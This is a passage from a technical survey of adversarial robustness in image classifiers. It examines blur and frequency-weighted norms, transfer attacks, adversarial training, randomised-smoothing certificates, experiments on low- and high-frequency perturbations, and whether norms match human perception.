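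The attack takes 20 steps of steepest ascent, each followed by an l2 projection. On a linear classifier, repeating these two operations converges to a perturbation proportional to M⁻²g, whereas the best one is proportional to M⁻¹g. Under the [1 4 1]/6 blur norm, for a classifier that uses only one pixel, the resulting perturbation changes the score only 80% as much as the best one. Rescaling the perturbation after each step instead of projecting it, or using the plain gradient with the l2 projection, would avoid the problem.

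The experiments measured transfer, which is how often a perturbation made for one network also fooled another. The comparison attacks were AutoAttack (a standard suite) and a Fourier-based attack, both limited to an l∞ norm of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, on networks other than the one attacked.

| Networks | Frame attack | AutoAttack | Fourier attack |
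|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |

These differences are large, but the attacks may not have had comparable limits. The paper matched the perturbation sets by volume, and in thousands of dimensions an ellipsoid can have the same volume as a cube and still extend many times further in some directions.

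The reported settings make this likely, because the frame uses only two frequencies along each axis, zero and the fastest possible alternation, under a window as wide as the image. If the windows wrap around at the edges, the norm reduces to a set of frequency weights that are close to zero between those two frequencies. On a 32 × 32 image, a wave with 8 cycles across the width is then less than a thousandth as large under this norm as a flat change with the same l2-norm.

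The results at doubled radii suggest the same conclusion. AutoAttack's transfer rate rose by 10 to 21 percentage points in three of the four rows, while the frame attack's rate changed by at most 1.3 points, so the radius was apparently not limiting the frame attack. Its perturbations transfer well, and the example images keep a reasonable structural similarity to the originals, but the experiments do not show that using a frame norm produces more damaging perturbations at equal strength.

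### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the attack looks for perturbations that raise the loss, and the network then updates its weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, training minimises the average over the data of

max { loss(x + δ, y) : N(δ) ≤ ε }.

For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, the inner maximum needs no search. The worst perturbation lowers the score in favour of the true class from y(wᵀx + b) to

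y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖_*,

so training against a norm means charging the classifier for the dual norm of its weights. Under the l2 blur norm, the charge is ε‖K⁻¹w‖₂, which penalises fine detail in the weights up to nine times as heavily as smooth variation.

The radius ε matters as much as the norm. Faghri and colleagues point out that if ε is large enough, the best a classifier can do is ignore the image and always predict the most common class. On CIFAR-10, they found that networks were most robust at a given test radius when trained at that radius. For linear classifiers on separable data, a vanishingly small penalty on the dual norm gives the most robust classifier with no need to choose ε, but they did not see this in deep networks. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the choice of penalty matters more as perturbations grow, at least for linear classifiers with few training examples.

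For deep networks, the l2 blur norm would add little computation, since a few Fourier transforms per attack step are far less work than a pass through the network. Existing l2 training code would work almost unchanged, because any network f can be written as h(Kx), where h(z) = f(K⁻¹z). Training f against the blur norm is therefore the same as training h against the l2-norm on blurred images, apart from the limits on brightness. *Frame the adversary* proposes training against its own ellipsoid but leaves the experiment to later work.

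### Whether robustness carries over to another norm

A network that is robust to every perturbation in one ball is also robust to every perturbation in any ball contained in it. There is no general guarantee for other balls, and the evidence on whether robustness transfers to them is mixed.

Faghri and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, under the Fourier-l∞ norm. At a radius of 20/255, accuracy was almost zero for all of them, including those trained against l2 and l∞ perturbations. Networks trained only to cope with common image corruptions were about as robust as the adversarially trained ones. Robustness to l2 and l∞ perturbations clearly failed to carry over to the Fourier norm, but the Fourier ball is also large. It contains perturbations with an l2-norm of 4.3, while the usual l∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows at most 1.7.

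Nuclear-norm attacks also broke l∞-trained networks, but at a radius where the perturbations had twice the l2-norm of those from the l∞ attack. Neither experiment fully separates the effect of changing the perturbation's shape from the effect of making it larger.

In tests by Liang and colleagues, a network trained against LPIPS perturbations on a 100-class version of ImageNet classified 75.0% of unaltered images correctly. Under the combined attacks, its accuracy was 40.9% at an l2 radius of 4.7 and 45.2% at an l∞ radius of 0.016. Training with one distance can thus give some protection under others, although LPIPS balls have no simple relation to lp balls and may contain many of the same perturbations.

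The linear calculation suggests that l2 training doesn't specifically discourage fine detail in a classifier's weights, and that any such detail brings the decision boundary closer under a blur norm. Whether deep networks behave this way depends on their gradients after training.

### A certificate from shaped noise

Randomised smoothing, the method behind the Wasserstein certificate, gives a guarantee without finding the worst perturbation. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at every pixel, the most common answer stays the same for every perturbation with an l2-norm below

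R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of any other, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. If p₂ = 1 − p₁, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

A change of variables gives a certificate for the l2 blur norm:

1. Define h(z) = f(K⁻¹z), so that h gives the same answer on the blurred image Kx as f gives on x.
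2. Smooth h with Gaussian noise σξ, where ξ has independent entries with standard deviation 1. The guarantee covers every change to Kx with an l2-norm below R.
3. A perturbation δ changes Kx by Kδ, so the answer is safe whenever ‖Kδ‖₂ < R.
4. Adding σξ to Kx has the same effect as adding σK⁻¹ξ to x.

The noise therefore has to pass through the inverse of the blur. Its flat component has the same strength as before, but its checkerboard component is nine times as strong. The variance averaged over all frequencies is 12 times as high. With σ = 0.25, the standard deviation at each pixel is about 0.87, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

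If the winning class still has probability 0.99, then R = 0.58, which covers a uniform shift of 4.6 grey levels or a checkerboard of 42 levels. Ordinary noise with the same σ and the same probability would cover only 4.6 levels of either perturbation. However, the probability will usually be lower, because the noise obscures fine detail. Blurring the input first reduces the noise to ordinary noise of strength σ, but it also reduces the image's finest detail to a ninth of its original strength. If the classes differ mainly in fine texture, no classifier can recover the texture lost in the noise.

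A wider blur makes this much worse. For a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of one pixel, the checkerboard component of the noise would have to be about 4,800 times as strong as the flat one. Setting a minimum for the frequency response limits the noise, but it also limits how strong a checkerboard the certificate covers.

### Published forms of non-uniform smoothing

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove the general version of this result. If a noise distribution gives a guarantee of radius R in an lp-norm, then passing the noise through an invertible matrix Σ gives

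‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ R,

with the probabilities measured under the new noise. The blur certificate is the case Σ = K⁻¹, p = 2. The same theorem covers l1 blur norms with Laplace noise. Earlier methods, ANCER and RANCER, certified ellipsoids by bounding how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change. ANCER aligned the ellipsoids with the pixel axes, and RANCER allowed them to rotate, as a blur norm requires.

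Hong and colleagues used independent noise with a separate strength for each pixel, because a full matrix for an ImageNet image would have more than 20 billion entries. These per-pixel strengths give a diagonal weighting, which fails the frequency and position tests. They did not test a blur or any other correlated noise. A convolution can be specified by its kernel alone, without the full matrix.

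Three ways of setting the noise strengths were compared: a fixed pattern with less noise near the image centre, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, and a pattern that a small network generates for each image. On CIFAR-10, the per-image version reached 77% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1, compared with 22% for uniform noise, 34% for ANCER and 11% for RANCER.

That result needs a serious qualification, because the proof holds the noise strength and the offset added to the image fixed while the perturbation varies. The generator computes both from the clean image, but in use the defender receives the altered image, for which the generator would produce different values. In an extreme case, a generator could classify the clean image and add an offset that turns it into a standard picture of that class. The certified radius would be very large, but an attacker could still make the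 generator misclassify the altered image.

Hong and colleagues regard the guarantee as sound because it concerns the clean image. The guarantee is mathematically valid for the classifier with those settings frozen, but a deployed system would not freeze them. Their fixed and dataset-wide patterns avoid this problem but brought much smaller gains in l2 radius, and the fixed pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

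They also measure the certified region by volume, reporting R times the geometric mean of the noise strengths. For the [1 4 1]/6 blur norm, this would be 2.6R, although the largest l2 ball inside the region still has radius R. The volume measure summarizes the whole region and gives no guarantee in any particular direction.

### Converting one guarantee into another

An l2 certificate also says something about the blur norm, but not much. Blurring with [1 4 1]/6 shrinks a perturbation at most ninefold, so

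‖δ‖₂ ≤ 9‖Kδ‖₂.

A certificate for l2 radius R therefore covers the blur ball of radius R/9, and a larger blur ball would contain checkerboards that the certificate does not cover. If R is 0.58, the blur radius is 0.065. A blur ball of that radius allows a uniform shift of half a grey level, whereas the l2 certificate covers a uniform shift of 4.6 levels.

The loss is not the same in both directions. Blurring never enlarges the l2-norm, so a certificate for blur radius R covers the whole l2 ball of radius R. The same reasoning gives the largest radius that an l2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees under other norms, on a 32 × 32 grey image:

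| Norm | Guaranteed radius | Pattern that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| l2 blur, [1 4 1]/6 | 0.11 | Checkerboard |
| IMED, σ = 1 | 0.014 | Checkerboard |
| Sobolev, order −1 | 0.007 | Checkerboard |
| l∞ | 0.031 | Equal change at every pixel |
| Largest l2-norm of a 4 × 4 cell | 0.125 | Equal energy in every cell |
| Sum of cell l2-norms | 1 | Change in one cell |
| Nuclear | 1 | Any rank-one pattern |
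| W₁, without normalisation | 0.71 | Exchange between two neighbours |

The radii are in different units, so a small number does not by itself mean a weak guarantee. For the blur, IMED and Sobolev norms, a flat change has the same size as in l2, so the number is the fraction of the flat change that remains covered.

The nuclear norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its l2-norm, so a nuclear attack of radius 0.25 should not reduce accuracy below the certified accuracy at l2 radius 0.25. But Kazemi and colleagues report 48.7% accuracy under such an attack on a smoothed ResNet-18 with a certified accuracy of 52.3%. This is probably because their radius applies to each colour channel separately, which allows an l2-norm of up to 0.43 over the three channels. Random error in the smoothed predictions could also contribute.

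## Experiments with low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations

Most experiments on spatial frequency keep an ordinary lp limit and control which frequencies the perturbation may contain. Their results are relevant to the common belief that adversarial perturbations consist of fine, high-frequency noise.

### How experimenters control the frequency

The usual tool is a mask. The experimenter transforms the perturbation into waves, keeps some coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and transforms back:

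δ_band = T⁻¹(m ⊙ T(δ)),

where T is the transform, m is an array of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. T is usually the Fourier transform or the discrete cosine transform (DCT), whose waves have a whole number of half-cycles across the image. Wavelet coefficients can be masked in the same way, which would restrict position as well as scale, but the experiments below all use waves.

On the 32 × 32 test image, consider a Fourier mask that keeps only waves with fewer than four cycles in each direction. This mask leaves the flat perturbation unchanged, removes the checkerboard, and keeps most of the block but little of the scattered pixels. Combining a mask with an lp limit amounts to using a norm that gives infinite weight to frequencies outside the band.

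The timing of the mask affects what an experiment measures. An attack that applies the mask at every step searches for the strongest perturbation within the band. Filtering a finished perturbation shows only how much of that perturbation's effect comes from the band. Other experiments involve no search and add a single wave or random noise from one band. Still others filter the training images and then attack the network in the ordinary way.

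### Low-frequency attacks on defended networks

By 2018, restricting perturbations to low frequencies had made several attacks more effective. This could have been because of the low frequencies themselves, or because any smaller search space is easier to search. To distinguish between these explanations, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared four DCT masks that kept the same number of coefficients from the lowest frequencies, the highest frequencies, a middle band, or a random selection. On ImageNet images 299 pixels wide, their main low-frequency mask kept 128 × 128 coefficients, 18% of the total.

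They attacked 1,000 images with the method that won a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, under an l∞ limit of 16/255. The targets were an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the competition's four best defences. Each defence cleaned or distorted the image, for example with a trained denoiser or random resizing, and then classified it with the same adversarially trained network.

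The low-frequency mask was more effective than the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space does not explain its advantage. Against the defended networks, it was also more effective than the attack with no mask in most settings, and the four cleaning steps gave almost no extra protection. The winning denoiser gave no extra protection when the attacker built the perturbation on the adversarially trained network behind it. Against the undefended network, the mask weakened the attack. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one, and were more robust only when the attack could use all frequencies.

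The low-frequency mask helped when the attack had a single step or had to produce a chosen label. With ten steps and any wrong label allowed, the unmasked attack on the adversarially trained network did about as well as the masked one. The mask evidently directed a short search to a region that adversarial training had left poorly defended. It also helped perturbations transfer to defended networks the attacker had not seen, where the attack could not search directly. These results don't mean that the worst perturbations are low-frequency, because the mask, like the caps on l1 attacks, is a restriction that could never help a perfect attack.

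The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network there, with a limit of 8/255, success fell steadily as the mask became stricter:

| DCT coefficients kept per channel | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% |

The network misclassified 12.9% of images without any attack. If the success rates include those errors, the attack in the last row still added about a third as many errors as the full attack, using 1.6% of the coefficients and no wave with more than 1.5 cycles across the image.

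Sharma and colleagues also found that the ImageNet perturbations were visible at 16/255 when the mask kept 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer, although unmasked perturbations at the same limit were not. They judged this by looking at examples, and the objects remained recognisable. An l∞ radius that keeps fine noise invisible can therefore be too large to hide smooth changes.

Faghri and colleagues restricted the frequencies of their Fourier-l∞ attack, which limits the strength of each wave but not the change to each pixel. In their examples on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, high-frequency attacks succeeded with a limit of 8/255 per wave, while low-frequency attacks failed until the limit reached 50/255. This agrees with the limited success of low-frequency attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, but part of the gap may come from a difference in the number of waves. A perturbation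 with k waves at full strength ε has an l2-norm of ε√k, so 26 waves at 50/255 have about the same l2-norm as all 1,024 waves of a channel at 8/255.

### The trade-off between frequency bands

A defence can improve robustness in one frequency band and reduce it in another. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped this by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, every wave had an l2-norm of 4 in each colour channel, a typical change of 32 grey levels per pixel, which is strong enough to see. The waves were chosen without regard to the classifier, so the maps measure average rather than worst-case sensitivity.

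The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. On images with random noise limited to a very narrow band at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

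The same trade-off appears with common image corruptions. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images each network classified correctly, averaged over five severity levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
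| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

Relative to the spectrum of a natural image, noise and blur mostly change high frequencies, and fog and contrast mostly change low ones. The adversarially trained network was already nine points worse than the ordinary network on unaltered images. Reduced contrast made it another 10 points worse, compared with 14 for the ordinary network, so only the fog result clearly shows a loss specific to low frequencies.

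Training on low-frequency noise did not fix the weakness. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. A network trained on it resisted low-frequency waves better but did worse on fog itself, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies. A frequency-weighted l2-norm ignores phases, so it gives fog and fog noise about the same size, even though training on fog noise made the network worse on fog.

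Training with more varied augmentations avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%, although the network became more sensitive at some frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves to training images greatly reduced a CIFAR-10 network's sensitivity at all frequencies, but the test used the same kind of wave as the training.

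### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Several defences have assumed that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Some, for example, compressed images with JPEG in the hope of removing the perturbation along with the fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by running a projected-gradient attack on every test image and averaging the spectra of the successful perturbations. The perturbations that fooled an ordinary network were roughly equally strong at all frequencies, while those that fooled an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the spectrum of a natural image.

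A perturbation with equal strength at every frequency can easily be mistaken for a high-frequency one, because photographs are dominated by low frequencies and because there are many more high frequencies than low ones. On a 32 × 32 image, only 225 of the 1,024 frequencies have fewer than eight cycles in each direction, so the higher frequencies account for 78% of the perturbation's squared l2-norm. If these higher frequencies are removed, an attacker can still concentrate a new perturbation on the lower ones.

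Transfer experiments support the same conclusion. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images with their low frequencies removed. Perturbations made for these networks transferred less well to an ordinary network as the filter removed more of the low frequencies, but perturbations made for the ordinary network often fooled the networks trained on the filtered images. High-frequency perturbations alone were therefore a poor way to attack an ordinary network, at least by transfer.

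#### The dataset

In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on several datasets. They generated l∞ perturbations of radius 8/255, then filtered them by frequency and added the filtered perturbations to the images. The high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part with the same number of coefficients for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but the low-frequency part did more for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs).

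CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes instead of ten. The spectrum of the images is therefore unlikely to explain the difference by itself, and the details that distinguish the classes probably matter too. When tested with single waves, the Tiny ImageNet network was much more sensitive to low frequencies, while both CIFAR networks were sensitive at both ends of the frequency range.

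#### The training

Huang and colleagues also compared the spectra of perturbations against three networks per dataset: one trained normally, one trained on low-pass filtered images, and one trained adversarially. Perturbations against the filtered-image and adversarially trained networks were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against the normally trained network.

If a network first applies a low-pass filter P to its input, it can be written as f(x) = h(Px). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at x is Pᵀ times the gradient at Px, so it contains no frequencies outside the filter's band. An l∞ attack adds some of these frequencies when it takes the sign of each entry, but the filter removes them, so they don't affect the output. A perturbation's spectrum therefore reflects both the network and the attack.

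#### The architecture

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with a fixed DCT of each 8 × 8 block. Without adversarial training, this raised accuracy under a 100-step l∞ attack for every architecture and dataset they tested, though the gains varied widely. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 0.003, DenseNet's accuracy rose from 19.6% to 58.4%, while ResNet-18's rose only from 60.8% to 62.7%.

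The radius of 0.003 is less than one grey level, and the larger radius of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255. The block DCT loses no information, since the original pixels can be recovered from its output. The gain must therefore come from what the later layers learn, or from removing the original first layers. Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of low frequencies, based on tests that mixed the DCT with trained filters.

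Another attack limited the change to each DCT coefficient instead of each pixel. At a limit of 0.003, every ordinary network fell below 1% accuracy, while the best DCT network kept 49.5%. Pixels could reportedly change by as much as 0.122, or 31 grey levels. Under the paper's definition of the transform, changing 64 coefficients by 0.003 can change a pixel by at most 0.024, so the experiment presumably scaled the coefficients differently. With either scaling, a limit of 0.003 on coefficients allows much larger pixel changes than the same limit on pixels.

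### Does relying on low frequencies make a network robust?

Huang and colleagues used their low-pass networks to test whether a network that uses only coarse detail is robust, as it would be if adversarial vulnerability came only from fine noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The middle columns use test images that keep only a central square of low-frequency Fourier coefficients, and the last column uses a 20-step l∞ attack of radius 8/255.

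| Training | Unaltered | 16 × 16 kept | 8 × 8 kept | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 46.7% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| On images with 16 × 16 kept | 92.0% | 91.5% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The low-pass network hardly needed high frequencies, but the attack still succeeded almost every time. The results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were the same. Filtering stops the attacker from using high frequencies but doesn't make the network less sensitive to low ones.

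Bernhard and colleagues used a gentler constraint. They trained on ordinary images but added a penalty whenever the network's outputs for an image and for its low-pass copy differed:

loss(x, y) + λ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖₂²,

where f(x) is the list of class scores. The attack was again ordinary l∞, with a radius of 0.03. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the best setting reached 41% accuracy under attack. A weaker filter on the same dataset gave 0%. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, no setting gave any robustness.

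They attribute this to the data, since most of the useful information in SVHN is at low frequencies and an ordinary SVHN network already ignores very high frequencies. Each dataset had its own architecture, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But a second experiment supports their explanation. When they removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images and then trained with the penalty, accuracy under attack rose to as much as 11%.

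Adding a matching penalty for a high-pass copy changed how the datasets ranked. The best results were 36% on the small ImageNet, 30% on SVHN and 12% on CIFAR-10. The best constraint also changed when Bernhard and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. A high-frequency penalty did not help on CIFAR-10 by itself, but with adversarial training it raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. On SVHN, using both penalties with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by one or two points.

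### Smoothness across values of p

In February 2026, Duhme and colleagues measured the smoothness of attacks with p from 1 to 2 on five convolutional networks, four transformers and four datasets. Besides Gaussian blurring, they smoothed the perturbation with a low-pass filter and recorded how much it changed. For a third measure, they predicted each pixel from the values and slopes around it and took the l2-norm of the errors, so a steady ramp of brightness counts as smooth.

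Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4. Sparsity, measured by how unequally the change is divided among the pixels, peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was near p = 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. Adversarial training raised the best p and made it more variable. For one transformer, Swin-T v2, the best p rose from 1.3 to 1.7.

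These trends may partly reflect the size of the perturbations. All three smoothness measures are based on the size of a difference, so doubling a perturbation doubles its apparent roughness. The study matched the attacks by their effect on accuracy, not by their size, and the measures do not normalize for size. Among equally effective attacks, the one under the l2-norm should have the smallest l2-norm, so it could score as smoother even if its pattern were no smoother. Dividing each perturbation by its l2-norm before measuring smoothness would show whether size contributes to the trends. Near p = 1, the results also depended on which algorithm made the attack. The study did not cover l∞, the norm used in most of the frequency experiments above.

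### Multimodal models

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) extends these tests to models that answer questions about images. The researchers gave eight open models images of noise from one frequency band at a time and asked whether a pattern was visible. They raised the contrast to find the level at which a model answered "yes" half the time, and defined sensitivity as 1 divided by that level. The models differed widely in which frequencies they detected best, and for some the answers depended strongly on how the question was worded.

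The researchers then tested whether this sensitivity predicts mistakes. They added band-limited noise to photographs from ten ImageNet classes, keeping its root-mean-square size, and therefore its l2-norm, the same in every band. They report results for two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. Both lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies they detected best, and removing those frequencies from the photographs also lowered accuracy the most. The noise is random, although Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call it adversarial, and no attack searched for the worst perturbation in each band. The result therefore extends the single-wave maps of 2019 to a new kind of model but provides little evidence about the models' adversarial robustness.

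### Using the results to choose frequency weights

A norm's frequency weights should be chosen so that the perturbation set contains changes that preserve the class. They shouldn't be based on the bands in which networks are weak, because those bands change with the dataset, the architecture and the training, and the weights would be out of date as soon as a defence worked. A network's sensitivity shows how hard the network will be to defend under a given norm. The visible perturbations at 16/255 are more useful for choosing the weights. If the aim is to allow only changes that people don't notice, they support a larger weight on low frequencies than on high ones.

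Testing one band at a time at a fixed radius also misses perturbations that combine bands. Take a linear classifier, and let D_low and D_high be the smallest l2 perturbations that reach its boundary using only low or only high frequencies. Suppose a norm gives the two bands weights h_low and h_high and combines them as a sum of squares. The distance D to the boundary under this norm satisfies

1/D² = 1/(h_low · D_low)² + 1/(h_high · D_high)².

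With D_low = 2, D_high = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the norm is l2 and D is 0.89. At a radius of 0.95, an attack restricted to one band would fail, but an attack using both would succeed. If the high-frequency weight is 1/9, as for a checkerboard under the [1 4 1]/6 blur, D falls to 0.11.

So for a linear classifier, measuring the size of the smallest successful perturbation in each band is enough to calculate robustness under any weights that are constant within the bands. Most of the experiments above don't give these sizes, because they report accuracy or error at one fixed perturbation size. For a deep network, the formula would give only an estimate even with those sizes. Testing the network under a frequency-weighted norm would still require an attack that searches all the frequencies at once.

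## Whether a norm can match what people see and what changes the class

The right frequency weights for a norm depend on what "small" means. Research on vision seems to support low weights for fine detail if a small change is one that people do not notice, but smooth shifts of brightness should have low weights if it is one that leaves the class intact. Both choices are open to the objection that a norm measures only the perturbation, while the underlying image also affects whether a change is visible or harmful.

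### Two arguments about fine detail

The visibility argument starts from contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the faintest contrast at which people can see a wave pattern. People have low sensitivity to very fine patterns. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) summarises this as greater sensitivity to lower frequencies and notes that common image compression relies on it. On this view, a checkerboard should have a smaller norm than a flat change of the same amplitude, as it does under a blur norm.

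This argument assumes that lower frequencies are always easier to see, which is only partly true. Sensitivity peaks at a few cycles per degree of visual angle and falls on both sides, so a very gradual or uniform shift is also hard to notice, especially without the original for comparison. The argument also assumes a fixed viewing distance. A norm defined on pixels gives the checkerboard the same size at any distance, even though its visibility changes. If a 32-pixel image spans 2 degrees of the visual field, the checkerboard has about 11 cycles per degree, well above the peak. If the image spans 16 degrees, the same checkerboard has 1.4 cycles per degree and is easy to see.

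The class-based argument for pyramid perturbation sets is that changes in lighting usually preserve an object, while strong changes to individual pixels can destroy it. Both premises have exceptions. A strong enough brightness shift turns most pixels black or white, and brightness can itself define a class, as with day and night scenes. Fine noise can leave an object's overall shape recognisable, particularly from a distance.

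Even if both arguments are right, a single norm can't match both what people see and what changes the class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people first notice a flat change at 4 grey levels and a checkerboard at 12, while the object stays recognisable up to a flat change of 60 levels or a checkerboard of 30. At equal amplitude, the flat change must have three times the checkerboard's norm to match visibility, but half of it to match the class.

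Changing the radius does not help, because it scales the checkerboard and flat limits equally. With the visibility norm, a radius that allows a checkerboard of 30 levels allows a flat change of only 10. A radius that allows a flat change of 60 levels also allows a checkerboard of 180, six times the safe amount. One norm with two radii would work only if the ratio of the checkerboard limit to the flat limit were the same for visibility and for class change.

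### What people noticed in experiments

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* measured the visibility of perturbations directly. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a perturbation one step at a time until they noticed a difference. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns, two of them from standard adversarial attacks.

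The results for the macaw do not fit the simple visibility argument. One pattern lowered the photograph's contrast by brightening every dark value and darkening every bright one by the same amount. The median participant noticed it at an l2 size of 4,402 on the 0–255 scale, or 8.5 grey levels per value. The median for noise from a projected-gradient attack was 1,049, or about 2 levels per value, so people were about four times as sensitive to the noise. However, the two patterns differ in more than frequency, because only the contrast change follows the image's edges.

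The threshold also depended on the perturbed area. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 levels for a patch of 8 × 12 pixels and 12 levels for a square of 101 × 101 pixels, which covers 106 times the area. The l∞-norm predicts equal thresholds and the l2-norm predicts a tenfold difference, but the actual difference was about threefold.

Position also affected what participants noticed, so no lp-norm can match their perception. They noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at 37 levels, but needed 62 levels when the same number of changes were scattered over the image. A norm that depends on how close together the changes are could reproduce this difference, but the eyes also attract attention, so the comparison does not show that compactness was the cause.

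The study also tested the earth mover's distance, the structural similarity index and distances between a neural network's internal features. None of them fitted the human data, and the l3-norm came closest of all the measures. The study appears to be the only experiment with people that compares a structured distance with lp-norms. Nobody seems to have tested whether blur, regional or multi-level norms match human vision better than an lp-norm does.

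*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) is more favourable to established measures of image quality. It collected people's scores for adversarial images and concluded that lp-norms are unsuitable and these measures are a solid alternative. The disagreement may be partly due to different tasks, since a measure could rank visible damage well without predicting when people first notice a change.

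### The same perturbation on different images

Ho and Wookey show two versions of a photograph of rocks under a clear sky, with the same amount of noise added in different places. The noise is obvious in the sky but hard to see among the rocks. Detail in an image hides other detail added on top of it, an effect vision researchers call masking.

Any norm that passes the position test gives the two patches of noise the same size, because moving a perturbation doesn't change its norm. A norm with fixed weights for each position could give them different sizes, but the weights would only work for photographs with the sky in the same place.

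Ho and Wookey also tried to exploit masking in an attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They changed only pixels that differed enough from their neighbours, moved all three colour channels in the same direction, and judged the results themselves. The changes were harder to see in some images, but in images with little fine detail, the attack made large changes to the few pixels it could use, and the results looked worse than those of the ordinary attack.

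Small movements raise the same problem. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, combine added noise with rotations, shifts and local warps. They point out that a warp changes an image most at high-contrast edges and little in flat areas. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, produces a perturbation that is large along every edge and zero in uniform regions. The shifted image looks natural, but adding the same perturbation to a plain sky would draw a faint outline, even though every norm gives the perturbation the same size in both cases.

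### What the tennis-ball image proves

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes two changes to a photograph labelled "tennis ball". One has an l2 norm of 24.3, equivalent to changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 16 levels, and is almost invisible. The other has a smaller norm, 23.2, but removes the tennis ball and leaves a strawberry. The example therefore concerns the class as well as visibility, although the paper acknowledges that the case is ambiguous because the image contains two objects.

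*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two clearer cases. A change of l2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. The paper shows each beside random noise of the same l2 size that leaves the animal visible.

These examples count against the l2-norm but not against all norms. The harmful changes form coherent shapes and the harmless ones are noise, so a norm that depends on how the changed pixels are arranged could rank them correctly. The multiresolution norm, for instance, is much smaller for random noise than for a solid patch with the same l2-norm.

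No norm can describe the class-preserving changes exactly, because a norm gives a perturbation the same size whatever image it is added to, and the same perturbation can change the class of one image but not another. For example, the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 only brighten existing lines when added to a faint 8. A norm ball that contains these strokes allows a change of class for the 3, and one that leaves them out excludes a harmless change to the 8. A small enough ball may still contain only class-preserving changes, while leaving out many others.

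### When the radius is too large

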